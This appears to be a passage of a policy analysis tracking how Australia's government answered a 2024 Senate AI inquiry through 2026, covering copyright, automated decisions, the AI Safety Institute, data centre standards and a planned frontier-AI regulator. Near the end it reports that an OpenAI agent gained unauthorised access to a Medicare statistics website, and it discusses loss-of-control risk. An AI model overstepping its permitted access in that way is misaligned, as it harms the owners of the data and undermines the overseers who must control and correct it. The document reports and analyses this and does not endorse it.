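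In Recommendation 7, the committee asked only for consultation. It said it had run out of time to study job losses, management by algorithm and possible new rights against surveillance, and left these to an inquiry by a House of Representatives committee. The House committee later advised the government and Safe Work Australia to develop a code of practice that would limit AI at work and ban final decisions "without any human oversight", according to Information Age's *Using AI to hire workers is high risk*. McGrath and Reynolds supported government consultation but did not want businesses forced to consult their own staff about adopting AI.

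### Copyright

The committee used its strongest language on copyright. Recommendation 8 refers to the "unprecedented theft" of creative work, but the committee was less certain about the law in the supporting chapter. The Australian Copyright Council said that training on copyrighted material without a licence "may constitute an infringement", and the committee wrote that if the practice was not already unlawful, it should be.

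Two of the three copyright recommendations ask for more consultation. The other, recommendation 9, would require developers to disclose the copyrighted works in their training data and pay for them. Disclosure matters most because creators can't easily claim payment if they don't know whether a company used their work.

Some witnesses wanted copyright law loosened instead. The Schools and TAFE Copyright Advisory Group noted that Australia lacks the broad "fair use" exception that American AI developers rely on as a defence. It saw this as a significant barrier to developing and using AI in Australia. The Copyright Agency, which licenses creative work, replied that developers already had plenty of material they could use lawfully, and that more than 24 copyright cases against them were under way in the United States.

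### Automated decisions

Recommendation 11 would let people ask how an organisation had made a substantially automated decision with a legal or similarly significant effect on them. Recommendation 12 came out of the royal commission into Robodebt, a welfare scheme that used automated calculations to demand money many people did not owe. The commission had asked for a consistent legal framework for automation in government services and a body to monitor the decisions. The government had already accepted these proposals, so the committee was mainly urging it to carry them out. Much groundwork remained, and the Attorney-General's Department told the senators it had not yet fully audited where the federal government used automated decisions.

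McGrath and Reynolds withheld their view on recommendation 11 until the department finished a consultation on the subject. But that consultation was about government decisions, while the Privacy Act also applies to many private companies. The consultation was a better reason to wait on recommendation 12 than on recommendation 11.

### Australian models and data centres

The committee considered sovereign capability, meaning a country's ability to use and manage AI without depending on others. It decided against a government-backed general-purpose model. The national science agency, CSIRO, had estimated that the computing equipment to build something like ChatGPT could cost close to $1 billion, compared with about $100 million to adapt an existing model. The committee preferred to support specialised models and applications in fields where Australia already had an advantage. It also mentioned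 First Nations perspectives. It did not say how much the government should spend.

Recommendation 13 is vaguer, asking only for a "coordinated, holistic approach" without targets or standards, which may help explain why the Coalition could support it. Yet in the Parliament of Australia's *Impacts of AI on the environment*, the committee reported that data centres might account for around 5% of Australia's energy use, and that some projections had this reaching 15% by 2030. It expected more efficient computing to slow the growth in energy and water use but not reverse it.

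### What the Greens and Pocock added

Shoebridge thought everyday uses of AI all carried some risk, and that the committee's focus on high-risk AI left them without enough scrutiny. He asked the government to start consulting on a national AI strategy covering investment, the workforce and the environment.

He also wanted guidance to stop companies from using old contracts, some signed before generative AI existed, to claim rights over a performer's voice or likeness. For data centres, he asked for updated building standards, incentives to use renewable energy, and reporting on energy and water use. He would allow automated decisions without human involvement only where the people affected would be better off. An agency could follow this rule by automating approvals and sending refusals to a person. The rule would have prohibited automated debt notices like those sent under Robodebt.

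Pocock supported every recommendation but thought some should "go further, faster". He wanted an urgent bill to clarify how the Copyright Act applies to generative AI, with money for enforcement and a register of copyrighted works. A register could help creators prove what they own, but it would not show what a company had used for training, so creators would still need the disclosure in recommendation 9.

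Pocock also asked the government to introduce legislation for the guardrails in the next sitting period. Consultation on them had closed less than two months earlier, and the government had not yet chosen between the three options. But he was writing at the start of what he thought might be the last sitting week before an election, and a bill not passed before the election would lapse.

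## What the government did, from December 2024 to December 2026

The government never introduced the guardrails bill that Pocock wanted, and its bill on AI-altered electoral material lapsed when Parliament was dissolved for the May 2025 election. Labor won, and Tim Ayres replaced Ed Husic as industry minister. Husic had opened the consultation on the guardrails by saying that "Australians want stronger protections on AI" (Australian Government, 2024). By the end of 2025, the government had decided to rely mainly on existing laws.

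### The National AI Plan

The government published its National AI Plan on 2 December 2025. Under the plan's safety chapter, *Keep Australians safe*, each regulator stays responsible for AI in its own field and reports any gaps in the law to a new AI Safety Institute.

This resembles Option 1 from the proposals paper but is weaker. Option 1 would have added the guardrails wherever they were missing, while the plan has no common list of duties to add. A company selling a CV-screening tool would still have to obey existing law but would have no new duty to test the tool first.

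The government promised it would "not hesitate to intervene" if more regulation proved necessary. It also cited a Treasury review, which found that consumers have the same protections for AI products as for any others. That finding doesn't settle whether a customer could claim against the developer of the underlying model, which ADM+S had doubted in its evidence to the senators.

The Productivity Commission, which advises the government on economic policy, supported relying on existing laws in its final inquiry report, *Harnessing data and digital technology*. It wanted technology-specific rules only as a last resort, because badly designed ones could hold back AI. It thought AI would probably raise labour productivity by about 4.3% over a decade, but said the estimate was very uncertain. McGrath and Reynolds had also called an AI Act a last resort in the Coalition's dissent, so the Labor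 government's position was now closer to theirs than to the report its own senators had supported.

### The AI Safety Institute

The government did grant the safety groups' main request, an AI safety institute. It announced the institute on 25 November 2025 and planned to have it running in early 2026. The institute covers "upstream" risks, which come from a model's capabilities and how developers build and train it, and "downstream" harms, which people experience when a system is used. It tests frontier models and advises ministers and regulators, but has no regulatory powers. According to Dudley-Nicholson's *AI on a budget*, it replaced an advisory body announced in 2024 that was supposed to develop the mandatory guardrails.

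The institute has A$29.8 million over four years from 2025–26, then $7.9 million a year from 2029–30. Pocock asked Ayres at a Senate hearing why its funding was so modest. Dudley-Nicholson put the British institute's budget at $120 million a year and the Canadian one's at $50 million over five years. On those figures, the British institute's annual budget is roughly 16 times the Australian institute's average of about $7.5 million over its first four years, and the Canadian one's is about a third larger.

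Australia and Canada spend about the same per person, but total spending matters more because testing a frontier model is no cheaper in a small country. The institute also started slowly, with only $3.5 million for its first financial year.

Ayres called the funding a "substantial investment" and said the institute would "get stronger and better over time". He also pointed out that the institute sits inside a government department, as its British and Canadian counterparts do. The comparison is a fair defence of its structure, but doesn't explain how it could match the British institute's work with a fraction of the money.

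### How the government answered the committee

The Australian Government (2026) responded to the senators on 1 April 2026, grouping its answers under seven themes: data centres, AI capability and adoption, safety and regulation, workers, copyright, automated decisions, and elections. Under each theme it listed the relevant recommendations and described its programmes, but it did not accept or reject the recommendations one by one.

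The government wrote that established laws would "remain the foundation" for dealing with AI risks, and it announced no AI Act. This amounted to rejecting the inquiry's first recommendation, though the government did not say so explicitly. *From patchwork to playbook* (Webb, Newcomb and colleagues, 2026), a law firm's briefing, later described a single economy-wide framework as ruled out.

The table shows where each recommendation stood in early December 2026, including policy changes made after the response.

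| No. | The committee's request | Done | Promised or under way | Not done |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A dedicated law on high-risk AI | Nothing | Narrower laws on frontier developers and large data centres | The economy-wide AI Act |
| 2 | A definition of high-risk AI | Nothing | Nothing | The definition |
| 3 | General-purpose models listed as high-risk | Nothing | Safety duties for frontier models only | The list |
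| 4 | More support for Australian AI | A grant programme and an AI platform for public servants | A further grant round in 2027 | A separate First Nations programme |
| 5 | Workers' rights in the definition | Nothing | Talks on AI safety at work | The definition |
| 6 | Safety law extended to AI | Submissions on AI to a review of the model safety laws | Advice to the responsible ministers | The extension itself |
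| 7 | Consultation on AI at work | Talks with unions and employers | Further talks | Nothing, since the committee asked only for consultation |
| 8 | Continued consultation with creative workers | Consultation, and refusal of a text and data mining exception | Possible copyright reforms | An agreed solution |
| 9 | Disclosure of, and payment for, training material | Nothing | Artists' control over the use of their work | Duties to disclose and pay |
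| 10 | Consultation on paying creators for AI output | Consultation on licensing more generally | Possible copyright reforms | A payment mechanism |
| 11 | A right to ask how automated decisions are made | A duty to describe them in privacy policies, from 10 December 2026 | The right is under consideration | The right |
| 12 | A framework for automated government decisions, and a monitoring body | Public consultation | The framework | The framework and the body |
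| 13 | A coordinated approach to AI infrastructure | National expectations for data centres | Binding standards, with legislation expected in early 2027 | The legislation |

The government's response was firmest on copyright. It said the government was not considering a text and data mining exception, which would let developers copy work to train AI without the owner's permission. This position protects creators' existing rights but adds no new ones, and it may do little about training overseas.

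The Attorney-General's Department had also consulted creators and technology companies on licensing, how copyright applies to AI-generated material, and a possible small claims forum for minor infringements. These priorities did not include disclosure of training data, which the committee had called for in recommendation 9.

Parliament had already passed one change on automated decisions. From 10 December 2026, organisations covered by the Privacy Act must state in their privacy policies what kinds of decisions affecting people's rights or interests they substantially automate, and what kinds of personal information they use. A rejected job applicant would learn that a company uses automation for decisions like hers, but not how it makes them. The government was still considering recommendation 11's right to ask how such decisions are made, along with a framework for automation in its own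 services. It had consulted widely on the framework but gave no date for it, and it gave no news of the monitoring body that the Robodebt royal commission had asked for.

The government's answer on jobs relied on weak evidence. It cited an official study which found that only 4% of workers were in occupations highly exposed to automation, and that the largest effects on employment were at least a decade away. The study was based on what GPT-4 could do. OpenAI had released GPT-4 in March 2023, and much more capable models were available by the time of the response. The government acknowledged that the effects were uncertain and promised more talks with unions and business.

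The government's response on elections came too late to meet the committee's main request, which was for voluntary codes on labelling AI content before the 2025 election. The National AI Centre published its voluntary guide in December 2025, seven months after the election. The government mentioned its 2024 electoral bill but not that the bill had lapsed. It said it would consider changes to electoral law after a parliamentary committee finished reviewing the election. An official taskforce had found that AI did not interfere with the running of the election and was unlikely to have affected trust in the results. That finding leaves open whether deepfakes misled voters about candidates.

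### Hunter Jay's objection

In *A Response To The Australian Government's Response To The Senate AI Report*, Jay welcomed the institute but argued that the government had ignored the two most important kinds of risk. One was misuse of highly capable models, for example to engineer a pandemic or attack critical infrastructure. The other was loss of control over AI, which he thought could become a danger in two to five years. He said a government responding to a report on adopting nuclear energy would certainly discuss physical safety. He also thought the institute was too small and slow, and wanted it to do technical research as well as evaluations.

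Jay was only partly right about misuse. The government had written that AI would "almost certainly amplify and reshape existing national security risks" and that the institute would test frontier models for safety. It also said the Department of Home Affairs was coordinating a group of agencies on synthetic biology and AI. But it didn't explain what the group was doing or what would happen if the institute found a dangerous model.

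His criticism about loss of control is stronger. The government didn't discuss how to make advanced systems act as people intend, or what it would do if developers failed to do so. Its National AI Plan had touched on the subject, listing artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most things a person can) among possible emerging threats for its security agencies.

### The change of course in July 2026

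The government's reliance on voluntary measures for data centres did not last long. In April it had described voluntary principles that it was developing with the states. On 15 July, Albanese, Ayres and Charlton, in *AI in Australia's interests*, announced legally binding "Australian Standards for AI". Large data centres would have to:

- underwrite their own new power supply
- pay the full cost of their connection to the grid
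- cut their power use when the grid needs it
- use water as efficiently as possible

A new Office of AI in the prime minister's department would design the standards, with legislation expected in early 2027. Information Age's *Govt to introduce AI data centre laws in policy pivot* called this a significant change of policy. The standards were still narrower than the committee's AI Act. They mainly covered data centres and AI training, and didn't set rules for a bank or an employer that uses AI to make decisions about people.

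The ministers also promised that no company should train AI on Australian creative work "without the artist's control". Information Age interpreted this to mean that companies would have to compensate creators. The ministers' release does not mention payment, however, and Baker McKenzie's *Australia charts a new course on AI regulation and policy* (2026) described only "potential copyright reforms". The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Office of AI* also gives the new office the job of enabling AI training in Australia. These aims could conflict, because developers who dislike the copyright rules can train their models elsewhere.

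Five days later the government set out five priorities for consumer safety, listed in MLex's *Australian government outlines AI consumer-safety priorities* (2026). They were:

- a "digital duty of care" for technology companies
- more privacy reform
- AI safety at work
- consumer protection against practices such as surveillance pricing, where a seller uses personal data to set prices
- the framework for automated decisions

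The government was still developing that framework three years after the Robodebt commission reported. Work on the duty of care moved faster. By November, the House of Representatives had amended a bill to create the duty, and the Senate Environment and Communications Legislation Committee had examined the bill in *Online Safety Amendment (Digital Duty of Care) Bill 2026* (2026).

### A new parliamentary inquiry and the Medicare breach

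On 20 August 2026, both houses of Parliament set up a Joint Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence. The Coalition proposed it and the government agreed. According to Webb and colleagues, its terms of reference covered 13 areas, including national security, productivity, copyright, data sovereignty and whether existing laws were adequate. The committee had about three months to report, with a deadline of 30 November, whereas the 2024 inquiry had taken eight months.

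Most of Parliament did not yet know about the incident that would dominate the new inquiry. On 18 June, an OpenAI agent (an AI system that carries out tasks by itself) had gained unauthorised access to the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, a public website for statistics on Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI told the government only in September. ABC News' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach* (2026) reported that the information the agent took had since become public, and that it was unclear whether the breach broke any Australian law.

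Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the direct consequences were minor but the incident was "completely unacceptable". The incident was far less serious than the loss of control Jay feared, but an AI system had broken into a government website less than three months after the government's response, and officials had no legal guarantee that the developer would tell them promptly.

OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised to the joint committee in October. He said the company had added monitoring so that staff could stop training if a model used the internet in a way it shouldn't. He also supported mandatory reporting of similar incidents, according to Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026).

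The committee sent Albanese its early advice on 12 October. It wanted independent experts inside leading AI companies to report on safety, and it wanted companies to be allowed to train new models in Australia only if they gave security agencies early access to them. That condition would give Australia some leverage over foreign developers, but only those that wanted to train there. The letter also caused a dispute about the inquiry's independence. The Queenslander reported that one senator was worried about political interference after claims that the government had vetted the letter (*‘Political’ concerns after AI inquiry’s letter vetted*, 2026).

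### The planned regulator

On 10 November, Albanese announced a new AI safety regulator and mandatory duties for every frontier AI company operating in Australia. The companies would have to manage serious risks, keep their models secure throughout development and use, allow independent evaluations, and rapidly report incidents, including "misaligned behavior", where a model acts against its developer's intentions. The regulator could impose significant penalties, but the government had not said how large.

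Several of these duties resemble the 2024 guardrails, but they apply to far fewer companies. In the CV-screening example, they might cover the American company that built the underlying model, but probably not the software company that adapted it or the retailer that used it to rank applicants.

The government also accepted all 18 recommendations from a rapid review of the Medicare breach. One was to "consider options" for reforming criminal law. According to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), one suggestion was a "failure to prevent" offence for companies that don't take reasonable steps to stop their models from causing harm, but accepting the recommendation did not commit the government to creating the offence. Albanese suggested that the full review was withheld for national security reasons.

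The AI Safety Institute would carry out the independent evaluations, which is much more demanding than advising ministers. The government had set the institute's budget before giving it this job. The Australian Computer Society, which represents technology workers, asked where the qualified testers would come from.

The joint committee released its final report later in November, with more than 40 recommendations. It backed a safety regulator and called for a permanent parliamentary committee on AI. Dynamic Business' *Parliament wants Australia to go its own way on AI* reported that the committee also wanted developers to pay Australian creators for training material or face penalties, and employers to consult workers before introducing AI. The committee supported training frontier models in Australia, subject to conditions, and wanted some computing capacity reserved for domestic use, according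 to Telecompaper's *Australian AI committee backs data centre investment and local compute*. The government has yet to decide which of these proposals to include in the legislation it expects in early 2027.
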